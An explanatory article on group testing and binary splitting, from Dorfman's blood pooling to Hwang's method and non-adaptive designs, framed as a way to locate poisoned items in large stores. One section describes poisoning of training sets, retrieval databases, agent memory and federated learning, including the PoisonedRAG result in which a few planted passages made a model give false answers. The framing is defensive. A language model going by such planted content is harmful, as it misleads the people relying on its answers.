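# Group testing and recursive binary splitting for locating poisoned items in a large store

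## What is group testing, and what does it assume?

Group testing is a way of finding a few bad items in a large collection by testing them in batches instead of one by one. It grew out of blood screening in the 1940s and is now a subject in its own right, between combinatorics and information theory, with uses in medicine, genetics, communications and computing. In the basic problem, k of the n items in a store are poisoned, meaning that someone has planted or altered them to make a system misbehave. Mathematicians call such items "defective", since they mostly study problems like faulty parts and infected patients. The searcher does not know which items are poisoned, but can take any subset of the store, called a pool, and run a single test on all of it. The test is positive if its result indicates at least one poisoned item in the pool, and negative if it indicates none. The task is to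 identify all k poisoned items with as few tests as possible.

In a store of 1,000,000 items, 10 of them poisoned, testing each item separately takes 1,000,000 tests, and 999,990 of them come back negative. Each negative result was almost certain beforehand, so the searcher learns very little from it. The result of testing a well-chosen pool of items together is harder to predict, and therefore more informative.

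### Dorfman's two-stage scheme

Group testing goes back to *The Detection of Defective Members of Large Populations*, a five-page note by the statistician Robert Dorfman (1943). His example was a programme that the US Public Health Service and the Selective Service System were then running to find every man with syphilis among those called up for the army. A laboratory analysed a blood sample from each man for an antigen that indicates infection, so N men required N analyses. Dorfman proposed mixing the blood of, say, five men and analysing the mixture. If none of the five carries the antigen, the mixture does not contain it either, and one analysis passes all five men. If the mixture tests positive, the laboratory analyses each of the five original samples separately (one draw yields enough blood for both rounds).

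How much this saves depends on how common the disease is. Suppose that each man has the infection with probability p, independently of the others, and that the pools hold s men each. A pool is free of infection with probability (1 − p)^s. The expected number of analyses per man is then

1/s + 1 − (1 − p)^s,

where 1/s is his share of the pooled test and the rest is the chance that his pool comes back positive and he needs a second one. Dorfman worked out the best pool size for a range of values of p. At a prevalence of 1% it is 11 men, and the laboratory does 20 analyses for every 100 men. At 5% the best size is 5 and the cost 43 per 100; at 15% the figures are 3 and 72. By 30% almost nothing is left of the saving, with 99 analyses per 100 men.

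He drew two conditions from this. The infection has to be rare, and observing a group once has to be easier than observing each member separately. The second condition is easy to overlook with blood, because mixing samples takes almost no effort, but it matters a good deal when a "test" means running or retraining a large model.

It is unclear whether wartime laboratories worked this way. Sobel and Groll (1959) wrote in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample* that pooling brought "a great saving" in blood testing during the war, while *Applications of Derandomization Theory in Coding* (2011) leaves the question open. Dorfman's scheme was certainly used later. Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett (2026) describe in *Group Testing* how the University of Cambridge screened its students in pools of about eight during the COVID-19 pandemic.

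Dorfman's formula gives an average, and it suits a health service that has a fair idea of the prevalence. Someone searching for poison may prefer a guarantee, since an attacker has no reason to spread the poisoned items in any particular way. The worst case is not hard to work out. Split the store into m pools of n/m items each. The first stage costs m tests. At most k pools can test positive, which happens when every poisoned item sits in a pool of its own, so the second stage costs at most k × n/m individual tests. The total is at most

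m + kn/m.

These two terms multiply to nk for any m, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have their smallest sum when they are equal. The best choice is therefore m = √(nk) pools of √(n/k) items each, and the whole search takes at most 2√(nk) tests.

For the million-item store, √(nk) is the square root of 10,000,000, or about 3,162. The searcher tests roughly 3,162 pools of 316 items, finds at most ten of them positive, and then tests the 3,160 or so items in those ten pools one at a time. That takes about 6,325 tests, compared with 1,000,000 for individual testing. If all ten poisoned items were in one pool, the total would drop to about 3,480. But if the ten items are placed at random, the chance that any two share a pool is only about 1.4%, so the search will usually need about 6,325 tests, which is also the worst case.

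Group testing saves less in a small store, and the savings depend more on which pools the poisoned items fall into. Aldridge and Ellis (2021), in *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic*, give the example of 15 people in three pools of five, two of them infected. The scheme takes 8 tests if the two are in the same pool and 13 if they are in different pools, only two fewer than testing everyone individually.

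The best pool size depends on k, the number of poisoned items, which someone who suspects poisoning rarely knows. A wrong guess can add many tests, though it doesn't make pooling useless. If the searcher plans for 10 poisoned items and the store holds 100, pools of 316 lead to up to about 34,800 tests, where the right pool size would have kept the total to 20,000. A more basic weakness is that the second stage uses 316 tests on a pool that most likely holds a single poisoned item, when repeatedly halving the pool would find that item in far fewer.

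### The OR rule

Dorfman's reasoning depends on a particular idea of what a test does: it is positive exactly when its pool holds at least one poisoned item. This is the OR rule, and it is the standard assumption in the field. In symbols, let u_i be 1 if item i is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and let x_ti be 1 if item i is in the pool for test t and 0 if not. The result of test t is

y_t = (x_t1 AND u_1) OR (x_t2 AND u_2) OR … OR (x_tn AND u_n),

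with y_t = 1 for a positive test and y_t = 0 for a negative one. The result carries no information about quantity, so a pool with one poisoned item and a pool with ten look the same.

A negative test means that every item in the pool is clean, but a positive test means only that at least one is poisoned. The searcher has to combine a positive result with others to find out which items are poisoned.

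A small example from Aldridge and colleagues shows how this combining works. Of eight people, persons 3 and 5 are infected. A pool of persons 1 and 2 tests negative, which clears both. Persons 3 and 5 each test positive alone. Three larger pools also test positive: persons 1 to 4, persons 5 to 8, and persons 3, 5 and 6 together. Persons 4, 6, 7 and 8 appear only in pools that also contain 3 or 5. Those pools would have tested positive anyway, so the six results would be the same whether or not any of these four were infected. The searcher therefore needs more tests, unless they already know that exactly two people are infected.

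Some problems outside medicine fit the OR rule very well. Aldridge and colleagues mention the problem of finding which files on a computer have changed. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from data. For practical purposes, a combined hash of many files differs from its stored value if and only if at least one of the files has changed. The changed files correspond to the poisoned items, and checking a combined hash is a pooled test.

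### When to choose the pools, and what counts as success

In adaptive testing, the searcher chooses each pool after seeing the earlier results. In non-adaptive testing, the searcher fixes all the pools in advance, so all the tests can run at the same time. Dorfman's scheme is in between, because the searcher fixes the first round of pools in advance but chooses the second round based on the results of the first.

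Which of these is practical depends more on time than on mathematics. A laboratory PCR test for COVID-19 takes four to six hours. Aldridge and Ellis judged that many laboratories could manage two rounds in a day but further rounds might delay results too much, so they considered only schemes with one or two stages, even though more stages generally mean fewer tests.

It also matters how sure the searcher has to be. Exact recovery means that the search returns the poisoned items, all of them, and nothing else. One can ask for this with certainty, so that the method works wherever the k poisoned items happen to be, or one can ask for it with high probability and accept a small chance of failure. (There is also approximate recovery, which tolerates a few misclassified items. That may be good enough for someone cleaning a large training set, where throwing out some harmless examples does little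 damage.)

Aldridge and colleagues report an interpretation by Gilbert and others in which requiring certain success, rather than success with high probability, means guarding against an attacker who sees the pools and then chooses which items to poison so that the search fails. Most real attackers are presumably weaker, because they plant their items before anyone has drawn up the pools. If the searcher then assigns items to pools at random, treating all items alike, the chance of failure is the same wherever the poisoned items are, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing their positions carefully.

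### Stores and poison in learned systems

A learned system is one whose behaviour comes from training on data, not only from rules that a programmer wrote. It can contain several kinds of store. One is the training set, where an attacker plants poisoned examples to make the trained model behave as the attacker wants. Another is the retrieval database, a collection of passages that a language model consults when it answers a question. A poisoned passage leads the model to a false or harmful answer without changing the model itself. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, may also keep a memory of notes from earlier work. A poisoned note can misdirect the agent in a later task, perhaps long after someone planted it. In federated learning, several participants each train a shared model on their own data and send in updates to the model instead of the data. Here the items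 are the participants, and a poisoned item is a malicious participant whose updates corrupt the shared model. Aldridge and colleagues note that Xhemrishi and others have already applied group testing to this problem.

Poisoned items can be very rare in a database and still affect a language model's answers. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) chose a set of questions and a false answer to each, for instance that Tim Cook is the chief executive of OpenAI. They planted five passages per question in a database of 2,681,468 clean ones, so the poisoned share for any one question was below 10 in 1,000,000. The language model gave the false answer to 97% of the questions, even though the attack did not use the inner workings of the retriever, the component that selects passages.

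None of these stores comes with a ready-made test like the chemical reaction a blood laboratory uses. Someone searching a learned system has to build a test, usually from a failure the system has already shown.

### The assumptions

The savings in Dorfman's scheme, and in the more efficient methods that followed it, depend on four assumptions.

Group testing assumes that few items are poisoned. Aldridge and Ellis advise against pooling for people who already have COVID-19 symptoms, because so many of them are infected that most pools would test positive. Aldridge and colleagues report a proof by Riccio and Colbourn that once the number of poisoned items, k, reaches 0.369n, where n is the total number of items, no method that must find every poisoned item with certainty can beat testing the items one by one. In a store of a million items, that threshold is 369,000 poisoned items.

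The tests have to be reliable. Dorfman ignored test errors and remarked in a footnote that syphilis tests detect the antigen even when it is heavily diluted. Other tests are less sensitive. *Correlation Improves Group Testing* (2021) describes how a pool of mostly healthy samples may then test negative, leaving the infected people in it undetected.

Group testing assumes that the searcher can pool any set of items. Engineers looking for broken links in a computer network cannot do this. They test links by sending a packet of data from one machine to another and checking whether it arrives, so the links in a pool must form a connected path.

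Lastly, the OR rule has to hold, and Dorfman described a case where it does not. Suppose a factory wants to reject every batch of a chemical whose impurity exceeds some limit. If it measures a mixture of samples from n batches, it gets their average impurity. To catch every bad batch, it has to retest whenever the average is above 1/n of the limit, and many of the pools it retests will contain only acceptable batches.

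## How does recursive halving find the poisoned items?

In 1957, Sterrett suggested a modest improvement to Dorfman's second stage. Instead of testing every item in a positive pool individually, the tester stops at the first poisoned item and tests the remaining items together, since they are probably all clean. With one poisoned item in a pool of 316, this takes about 160 tests on average instead of 316, while repeatedly halving the pool takes at most nine.

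Aldridge and colleagues credit Sobel and Groll with the idea of splitting a set recursively. Sobel and Groll had industrial inspection in mind, with examples such as faulty capacitors and Christmas tree lights. They pointed out in *Group Testing to Eliminate Efficiently All Defectives in a Binomial Sample* that an inspector knows the batch size from the start, whereas the blood-testing literature treated the number of people as unknown and very large.

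### Binary splitting step by step

Binary splitting finds one poisoned item in a pool, or establishes that there is none:

1. Test the whole pool. If the result is negative, every item in it is clean, and the search stops.
2. If the pool consists of a single item, that item is poisoned, and the search stops.
3. Otherwise, test one half of the pool.
4. If that half is positive, continue with it. If it is negative, continue with the other half. Go back to step 2.

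Step 4 saves tests because the searcher already knows that the pool holds at least one poisoned item. If one half tests clean, the other half must contain a poisoned item, so the searcher doesn't need to test it. Each halving therefore takes one test instead of two, and the searcher finds a poisoned item in a positive pool of s items after at most ⌈log2 s⌉ further tests (the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number). If s is odd, the searcher can round the size of the tested half up or down.

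A positive test on one half reveals nothing about the other half, which may also hold poisoned items, so a single run of binary splitting doesn't always find every poisoned item in the pool. *The capacity of non-identical adaptive group testing* (2014) discusses an earlier method that tests both halves every time and judges it inefficient, because usually only one of them contains a poisoned item. Following one half to the end and then coming back for the rest takes fewer tests.

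Baldassini, Johnson and Aldridge (2013) prove in *The Capacity of Adaptive Group Testing* that if the items are numbered and the search always tests the lower-numbered half first, it finds the poisoned item with the lowest number and clears every item before it. This is because the search moves to a higher-numbered half only after a negative test has cleared the lower one.

### A store of 16 items

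Suppose a store holds 16 items, items 6 and 13 are poisoned, and the searcher doesn't know how many are poisoned. They run binary splitting on the whole store, remove the poisoned item it finds and all the items it clears, and run it again on what remains. When a pool has an odd number of items, they test the smaller part.

| Test | Pool | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | positive | The store holds at least one poisoned item |
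| 2 | 1–8 | positive | At least one is in 1–8; 9–16 remain open |
| 3 | 1–4 | negative | 1–4 are clean, so 5–8 hold a poisoned item |
| 4 | 5–6 | positive | Item 5 or 6 is poisoned, or both; 7–8 remain open |
| 5 | 5 | negative | 5 is clean, so 6 is poisoned |
| 6 | 7–16 | positive | At least one more poisoned item remains |
| 7 | 7–11 | negative | 7–11 are clean, so 12–16 hold a poisoned item |
| 8 | 12–13 | positive | Item 12 or 13 is poisoned, or both; 14–16 remain open |
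| 9 | 12 | negative | 12 is clean, so 13 is poisoned |
| 10 | 14–16 | negative | No poisoned items remain |

The search takes ten tests and never tests item 6 or item 13 alone. Testing every item separately takes 16 tests, and Dorfman's scheme with four pools of four takes 12. Testing both halves of every positive pool would take 15, but the searcher could run those in five rounds. The searcher has to run the ten tests in the table one after another.

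Three of the ten tests are needed only because the searcher doesn't know k. A searcher who knew there were exactly two poisoned items could predict the results of tests 1, 6 and 10, and would need only the other seven.

### What repeated halving costs

The cost for a store of any size follows from the same steps. To find one poisoned item, the searcher tests everything that remains, which takes one test, and then halves at most ⌈log2 n⌉ times. After k such rounds, one more test of the remainder comes back negative and ends the search. The total is at most

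k(⌈log2 n⌉ + 1) + 1,

which is k log2 n plus a term of order k. In the million-item store, log2 n is just under 20, so ten poisoned items take at most 10 × 21 + 1 = 211 tests, compared with about 6,325 for Dorfman's scheme.

The number k appears in this formula but not in the procedure. The searcher doesn't have to estimate it beforehand, and a wrong idea of it does no damage, because the last negative test shows that the search is complete. This is a real advantage for someone who suspects poisoning. (If the searcher does know k, they can leave out the tests of the remainder. Baldassini and colleagues give the cost in that case as k⌈log2 n⌉, or 200 tests here.)

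Repeated halving can need more tests than individual testing when poison is common. If every item is poisoned, it needs n(log2 n + 1) tests, according to Yao, Nikolopoulos and Fragouli (2023) in *A Diagonal Splitting Algorithm for Adaptive Group Testing*, while individual testing needs n. For the million-item store, the guarantee above is no better than individual testing once roughly 47,600 items are poisoned.

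### Why the early tests waste information

Repeated halving still uses more tests than it needs to when k is above one. In the million-item store, each of the ten poisoned items has an even chance of being in the first half tested, so the chance that this half is clean is about 1 in 2^10, or 0.1%. The test is almost certain to be positive, so the searcher learns almost nothing from it. The next test, on a quarter of the store, isn't much better, because a quarter is clean with a probability of about 6%. A pool doesn't have an even chance of being clean until it is down to about a sixteenth of the store. Each new round starts with similarly uninformative tests until few poisoned items remain.

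One repair is to start with smaller pools. If the searcher divides the store into k parts of n/k items, each part holds one poisoned item on average, and repeated halving can then deal with the parts one after another. A part with no poisoned items costs one test. A part with k_i of them costs at most k_i(⌈log2(n/k)⌉ + 1) + 1. Adding this up over all the parts gives

k⌈log2(n/k)⌉ + 2k,

however unevenly the poisoned items are spread. In the standing example the parts have 100,000 items each, and the total is at most 10 × 17 + 20 = 190 tests. The main term has fallen from k log2 n to k log2(n/k), a saving of k log2 k, or about 33 tests when k is 10. Part of this goes on the extra test that closes each part.

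### Hwang's generalized binary splitting

Frank Hwang published a more refined version in 1972. His method adjusts the pool size as the search goes on, so that each new pool has a roughly even chance of testing positive. In the steps below, n is the number of items that remain, and k is the number of those that are poisoned.

1. If n is at most 2k − 2, test the remaining items one by one and stop. With so much poison, pooling no longer helps.
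2. Otherwise, test a pool of 2^α items, where α is the largest whole number for which 2^α is no more than (n − k + 1)/k.
3. If the pool is negative, remove all its items from the store.
4. If it is positive, find a poisoned item in it by halving, which takes α further tests. Remove that item and every item cleared on the way, and reduce k by one.
5. Go back to step 1 with the new values of n and k, and stop when k reaches zero.

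Because the pool size is a power of two, every halving comes out even, but the chance of a positive result is not exactly one half. With k = 10 in a large store, that chance is between about 40% and 65%, depending on where (n − k + 1)/k falls between two powers of two. *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* (2019) examines a related method for stores with more poison and finds that other pool sizes can lower the average number of tests but not the worst case.

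For the million-item store, (n − k + 1)/k is about 99,999, so α is 16 and the first pool has 65,536 items. That pool has a 49% chance of testing positive.

A rough count shows why the search needs few tests. Suppose the searcher keeps the pools at 65,536 items throughout. Finding each poisoned item takes 17 tests, one for the pool and 16 for the halvings, so finding all ten takes 170. Every other test is negative and clears 65,536 items, and the store has only enough items for 15 such pools. So the search takes at most 185 tests.

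Hwang's guarantee holds for any n and any k of at least 2. It is stated relative to the counting bound, the smallest number of yes/no tests that could tell all the possible sets of k poisoned items apart. *Sharp Estimates for Optimal Multistage Group Partition Testing* (2024) gives the guarantee as at most k − 1 tests more than the counting bound rounded up to a whole number. Baldassini and colleagues give a slightly weaker version, the unrounded bound plus k. The first version implies the second because rounding up adds less than one test. For the standing example, the guarantee is 187 tests.

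A small store gains nothing from the refinement. With 16 items and k = 2, there are 120 possible pairs, so the counting bound, rounded up, is 7 tests, and Hwang's method needs at most 8. It uses all 8 if items 6 and 13 are poisoned. The pool 1–4 tests negative, the pool 5–8 tests positive, and two halvings find item 6. The pool 7–14 then tests positive, and three more halvings find item 13. Plain repeated halving, with k known, happened to need only 7 tests for this pair.

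### If the guess of k is wrong

Unlike repeated halving, Hwang's method needs a value for k. Yao and colleagues note that an upper bound on k also works, but that the method's large benefits require the exact number. They don't quantify the loss from using a bound, but it can be worked out for an example.

Suppose the searcher assumes there are 100 poisoned items in the million, but there are only 10, evenly spaced. Hwang's steps then take about 1,500 tests, seven times as many as repeated halving, which doesn't need a guess. Around two thirds of those tests come after the tenth poisoned item has been found. The searcher still expects 90 more in a shrinking store, so they test smaller and smaller pools, and finally test the last 178 items one by one. Testing all the remaining items together in one pool after each find, as repeated halving does, would add ten tests and save about a thousand.

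A guess that is too low is more dangerous. If the searcher assumes five poisoned items when there are ten, the procedure stops after the fifth and leaves the other five in the store. The pools would also be too large, starting at 131,072 items with a 75% chance of a positive result, but this wastes relatively few tests. Again, a closing test of the remainder would reveal the mistake. If it is positive, the searcher raises k and continues. Anyone searching for deliberate poison should probably include that test even when they feel sure of the number.

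The searcher can also estimate k first. Aldridge and colleagues cite methods that do this accurately with a number of tests proportional to log n, all fixed in advance. Sobel and Groll's second paper, from 1966, describes a procedure that uses the results so far to set the size of each new pool and doesn't require a firm value for k. The procedure uses few tests, but the pool sizes are laborious to compute. According to Yao and colleagues, the work of computing them all beforehand grows as n^4, and they could simulate the method only on populations of 16.

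### Later improvements

Hwang's method is already within k − 1 tests of the counting bound, which left little room for improvement. Baldassini and colleagues analyse a version that doesn't restrict pool sizes to powers of two and chooses each pool so that a negative result is slightly less likely than a positive one. This reduces the excess over the counting bound from k to less than k/2 on average.

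Allemann (2013), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Combinatorial Group Testing*, improved the worst case by replacing plain halving with more complicated procedures whose pools overlap. This reduces the excess to about 0.255k plus smaller terms. The improvement hardly matters for ten poisoned items, because Hwang's excess is at most nine tests. With 1,000 poisoned items in a million, Allemann's method would save over 700 of roughly 12,400 tests, or 6%. That saving is probably too small for many people to give up the simpler method, which they can write down in five lines.

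Repeated halving runs one test at a time, so 211 tests mean 211 rounds of waiting. Yao and colleagues wanted fewer rounds, so their diagonal splitting method tests several pools of different sizes in each round. For 16 items, the first round tests items 1 and 2 individually and the pools 3–4, 5–8 and 9–16. In the next round, the searcher divides each positive pool in the same way. With items 6 and 13 poisoned, this takes 15 tests in three rounds, compared with ten tests in ten rounds for repeated halving. The method needs no value for k and never takes more than log2 n rounds.

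In simulations with 1,024 people, diagonal splitting took about 20% more tests than Hwang's method, which had the advantage of knowing k. That figure is an overall comparison across infection levels from one person to the whole population, and it doesn't apply to a large store with very little poison. By Yao and colleagues' formula, diagonal splitting takes about 850 tests on average for a store of 2^20 items (slightly more than a million) with ten poisoned, more than four times the maximum for Hwang's method. But it needs at most 20 rounds, which may justify the extra tests if many can run at the same time.

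### Searching saved versions

Some stores keep a history of every write, so halving can search the history instead of the items. Software developers routinely do this with Git, the program most of them use to keep versions of their code. Its bisect command helps them find the change that introduced a fault. The developer names an old version that works and a newer one that fails. Git loads a version about halfway between them, and the developer tests it and reports the result. Git then repeats the process between the closest working and failing versions found so far, until the two are next to each other.

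This is binary splitting with a particular choice of pools. If each write adds one item and nothing leaves the store, version 8 is the pool of items 1 to 8. Under the OR rule, versions work until the first poisoned item is added and fail from then on. In the 16-item store, version 8 fails, version 4 works, version 6 fails and version 5 works, so write 6 added the first poisoned item. A history of a million writes needs at most 20 tests. The searcher doesn't have to assemble the pools, because the saved versions already exist.

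But the search finds only the first poisoned item. Every version from 6 onwards contains item 6 and fails because of it, so testing more saved versions can't reveal item 13. To find it, the searcher has to rebuild the later versions without item 6, check that the newest one still fails, and search again between writes 7 and 16. That requires a store that can replay its writes, and not just one that keeps old copies. The write that the search finds may also be harmless by itself, if the failure takes several items together and this write merely completed the set. (Delta debugging, a method for cutting a failing input down to a small part that still fails, can deal with such combinations.)

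Deletions cause a different problem. Suppose write 3 adds a poisoned item, write 7 deletes it, and write 13 adds another. Versions 3 to 6 fail, versions 7 to 12 work, and versions from 13 on fail. The search tests version 8, finds that it works, and then looks only at later versions, so it ends at write 13. That is the right answer for cleaning the current store, but it is ten writes too late for establishing when the attacker first got in.

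## How few tests are enough, and can they all be run at once?

A searcher needs at least 178 yes/no tests to guarantee finding ten poisoned items among a million, no matter how they choose the pools.

### The counting bound

After T tests the searcher has a sequence of T results, each positive or negative, and there are only 2^T such sequences. Choosing the pools adaptively doesn't add any, because the earlier results determine the next pool. The searcher bases the answer on the results, so a method with T tests can give at most 2^T different answers. A method that is always right needs a different answer for every set of items that might be the poisoned one. With k poisoned items among n, the number of such sets is "n choose k", written C(n, k), so

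2^T ≥ C(n, k), or T ≥ log2 C(n, k).

This is the counting bound. For the million-item store, C(n, k) is about 2.8 × 10^53 and its base-2 logarithm is 177.5, so at least 178 tests are needed. A quick estimate of log2 C(n, k) comes from its lower and upper bounds, k log2(n/k) and k log2(en/k), where e is about 2.718. Here they are about 166 and 181.

Accepting some risk of failure hardly lowers the minimum. Baldassini and colleagues proved that if every set of k items is equally likely to be the poisoned one, then

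probability of success ≤ 2^T / C(n, k).

A method with T tests can return at most 2^T different sets, and it succeeds only if the true set is one of them. With 177 tests, the searcher succeeds at most 70% of the time. Each test removed halves that limit, so with 170 tests the searcher succeeds at most 0.5% of the time. An older, much weaker bound, which Aldridge and colleagues also give, would allow a success rate of up to 96% with 170 tests.

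The counting bound also gives a way to compare methods. The rate of a method is log2 C(n, k) divided by the number of tests, or the average number of bits of information that the searcher gains per test. It can't exceed 1. A test yields a full bit only if both results are equally likely beforehand. If the chance of a positive result is q, the test yields

h(q) = −q log2 q − (1 − q) log2(1 − q)

bits on average. Testing half of the million-item store, as repeated halving does first, yields only about 0.011 bits. Testing a single item yields 0.00018 bits.

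The table shows the most tests each method can need to find ten poisoned items in a million. The last column gives the number of rounds, which is how many times the searcher has to wait for results before choosing more pools or giving an answer.

| Method | Tests | Rate | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every item separately | 1,000,000 | 0.0002 | 1 |
| Dorfman's two stages | about 6,325 | 0.03 | 2 |
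| Repeated halving | 211 | 0.84 | up to 211 |
| Halving within ten parts | 190 | 0.93 | up to 181 |
| Hwang's method | 187 | 0.95 | up to 187 |
| Counting bound | 178 | 1.00 | – |

Halving itself provides most of the saving. The refinements remove another 24 tests, which matters only if each test is expensive. They make a larger difference when more items are poisoned. Aldridge and colleagues show that if k grows in proportion to n^α, with α between 0 and 1, the guaranteed rate of repeated halving approaches 1 − α, while that of Hwang's method approaches 1. With 1,000 poisoned items in a million, α is one half, and repeated halving needs up to 21,001 tests, compared with up to 12,401 for Hwang's method.

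### Where pooling stops paying

When a large share of the store is poisoned, no known method gets down to the counting bound, and eventually pooling doesn't help at all. The smallest possible pools show roughly where this happens. Suppose the searcher tests items in pairs. A negative result clears two items with one test. After a positive result, the searcher tests one of the two alone. If it is clean, the other must be poisoned; if it is poisoned, the other goes back into the store. In the worst case every poisoned item takes two tests and no clean item is cleared along the way, so the total is

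(n − k)/2 + 2k = n/2 + 3k/2.

This is less than n only if k is below n/3. Hu, Hwang and Wang conjectured that n/3 is the limit for every method that has to be certain, including those with larger pools. Riccio and Colbourn proved a limit of 0.369n. For a million items, it is therefore unknown whether pooling can save any tests when between about 333,000 and 369,000 items are poisoned. At n/3 the counting bound is about 918,000 tests, so it doesn't rule out a saving of 8%, but nobody knows how to achieve that.

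The limit moves slightly if the searcher wants to minimize the average number of tests instead of the maximum. *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* cites a proof by Ungar that, when each item is poisoned independently with the same probability, testing each item individually is best if that probability exceeds (3 − √5)/2, or about 38%. Below that threshold, testing pairs does better.

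Well below these limits, methods like Hwang's still need close to the fewest tests possible. If 100,000 of a million items are poisoned, the version in that paper uses pools of eight and needs at most about 512,500 tests, while the counting bound is about 469,000. Its worst case stays within 11% of the bound until half the store is poisoned.

### Using prior suspicion

The counting bound treats every set of k items as equally likely. A searcher often knows better, because some items come from an unvetted source, or arrived shortly before the trouble began. The number of sets then gives way to their entropy,

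H = sum over all sets S of P(S) × log2(1/P(S)),

where P(S) is the probability that S is the poisoned set. If all sets are equally likely, H is just log2 C(n, k). Otherwise it is smaller. No method that is always right can use fewer than H tests on average.

To benefit from this, the searcher has to split the store by probability instead of by number. Suppose one of 16 items is poisoned. Item A is the culprit with probability 1/2, item B with probability 1/4, and the other 14 share the rest equally. Plain halving takes four tests. A searcher who tests A alone, then B alone, and then halves the remaining 14 needs 2.46 tests on average, and the entropy is 2.45. The maximum rises from four to six, however, because the searcher now reaches the unlikely items late. For a single poisoned item, the best order of splits comes from Huffman coding, a standard method of data compression that gives common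 symbols short codewords. (*Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime* uses it for equally likely items, where it tells the searcher how to halve a pool whose size isn't a power of two.)

The best splits are harder to find when there are several poisoned items, but a crude method can capture most of the gain. Suppose that 10,000 of the million items come from an unvetted website. The searcher thinks it 90% likely that all ten poisoned items are among them, and otherwise has no idea where they are. The entropy is then about 118 bits instead of 177.5. The searcher first tests the other 990,000 items in one pool. If that test is negative, Hwang's method finds the ten items in the suspect 10,000 with at most 121 more tests. If it is positive, the searcher runs the full search, which takes at most 187 more. The average is at most about 129 tests.

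The worst case is now 188 tests, so the guarantee doesn't improve. But a mistaken suspicion adds only one test, because the searcher still checks the trusted items. Skipping them would be much riskier, since an attacker who knows which sources the searcher trusts has good reason to plant poison there.

### Fixing all the pools in advance

Hwang's method may need 187 rounds, or almost eight days if each test takes an hour. A searcher with enough machines may prefer a non-adaptive design, even if it takes more tests.

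The simplest such design is to choose the pools at random. Each item joins each pool with probability 1/k, independently of everything else. In the standing example, a pool then has about 100,000 items, one of them poisoned on average, and tests negative about 35% of the time. The searcher needs a decoding rule to work out from the results which items are poisoned.

An example from Aldridge and colleagues, with seven items and five pools, illustrates two such rules. A 1 means that the item is in the pool.

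| Pool | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Item 6 | Item 7 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | positive |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | negative |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | positive |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | positive |

The first rule is COMP, short for "combinatorial orthogonal matching pursuit" and named after a related method in signal processing. COMP clears every item that appears in a negative pool and classifies the rest as poisoned. Pool 1 clears items 1, 3 and 6, and pool 3 clears item 5, so COMP classifies items 2, 4 and 7 as poisoned.

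*Group testing algorithms* (Aldridge, Baldassini and Johnson, 2013) introduced the second rule, DD, short for "definite defectives". DD first clears the same items as COMP. If a positive pool then has only one uncleared item left, that item must be poisoned. Item 2 is the only one left in pool 4, and item 4 is the only one left in pool 5, so both are poisoned. Item 7 appears only in pool 2, together with items 2 and 4, so the results would be the same whether or not it was poisoned. DD treats it as clean because poison is rare.

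If the tests are reliable, COMP flags every poisoned item but may also flag clean ones, while DD flags only poisoned items but may miss some. COMP is therefore probably the better choice for someone cleaning a training set, and DD for someone about to expel participants from a joint project.

### What random pools cost

The number of pools that COMP needs follows from looking at one clean item. A pool clears it if the pool contains the item and none of the k poisoned ones. If each item joins a pool with probability p, this happens with probability p(1 − p)^k, which is largest at p = 1/(k + 1) and is then roughly 1/(ek). The chance that none of T pools clears the item is therefore about e^(−T/(ek)), and in the whole store about n × e^(−T/(ek)) clean items remain uncleared. This number falls to one when

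T = e k ln n,

or about 375 tests in the standing example.

COMP only begins to work at that figure, so a careful searcher would use more tests. The approximation also slightly underestimates the number of tests needed when k is as small as ten. The exact formula predicts that about 1.5 clean items will remain uncleared after 375 tests, and it takes about 520 tests to bring the chance of any mistake below 1%.

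A better design places every item in the same number of pools. In the simpler design, some items end up in unusually few pools by chance, and these are the ones COMP fails to clear. Aldridge and colleagues report that this change lowers the number of tests COMP needs to k ln n/(ln 2)^2, or about 288 here. Each item is then in about 20 pools, and each pool has about 69,000 items and an even chance of testing negative. Hwang's first pool, with 65,536 items, is almost the same size because it also aims for a roughly even chance. DD needs even fewer tests, about 240 by the corresponding formula.

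The most thorough rule is to find the smallest set of poisoned items that would explain all the results. This makes the best use of the tests, but it can take too much computing for a large store, because it is a form of the NP-hard set cover problem. In simulations with 500 items, ten of them poisoned, faster approximations did almost as well, DD was not much worse, and COMP did worst.

With unlimited computing time, fixed random pools can match the counting bound in large stores, as long as k grows no faster than about n^0.409. For a million items, that corresponds to roughly 290 poisoned ones. Beyond this point there is a second requirement, which has to do with items like item 7 above. If a poisoned item only ever appears in pools with other poisoned items, removing it from the answer changes none of the results, so the searcher can't tell that it is poisoned. Every poisoned item therefore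 needs at least one pool in which it is the only one. In the better design, each item is in L = (ln 2)T/k pools, and each of those has an even chance of containing no other poisoned item. The chance that an item never gets such a pool is about 2^(−L). To make this unlikely for all k items, L must be larger than log2 k, which means

T > k log2 k / ln 2.

For k = 10, this second requirement is 48 tests, so the counting bound is stricter. For k = 1,000, it is about 14,400 tests, above the counting bound of 11,402. The two requirements are equal at k = n^0.409. Coja-Oghlan and colleagues proved that every fixed design must meet the second requirement, and they devised a design that reaches the limit with a reasonable amount of computing. Aldridge and colleagues know of no attempt to implement it.

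The same requirement limits how much poison fixed pools can handle. According to *Rates of adaptive group testing in the linear regime*, if a constant share of the store is poisoned, however small, testing each item separately is the best fixed design as the store grows without bound. At 1% poison, however, the formula above exceeds n only in stores of more than 10^22 items.

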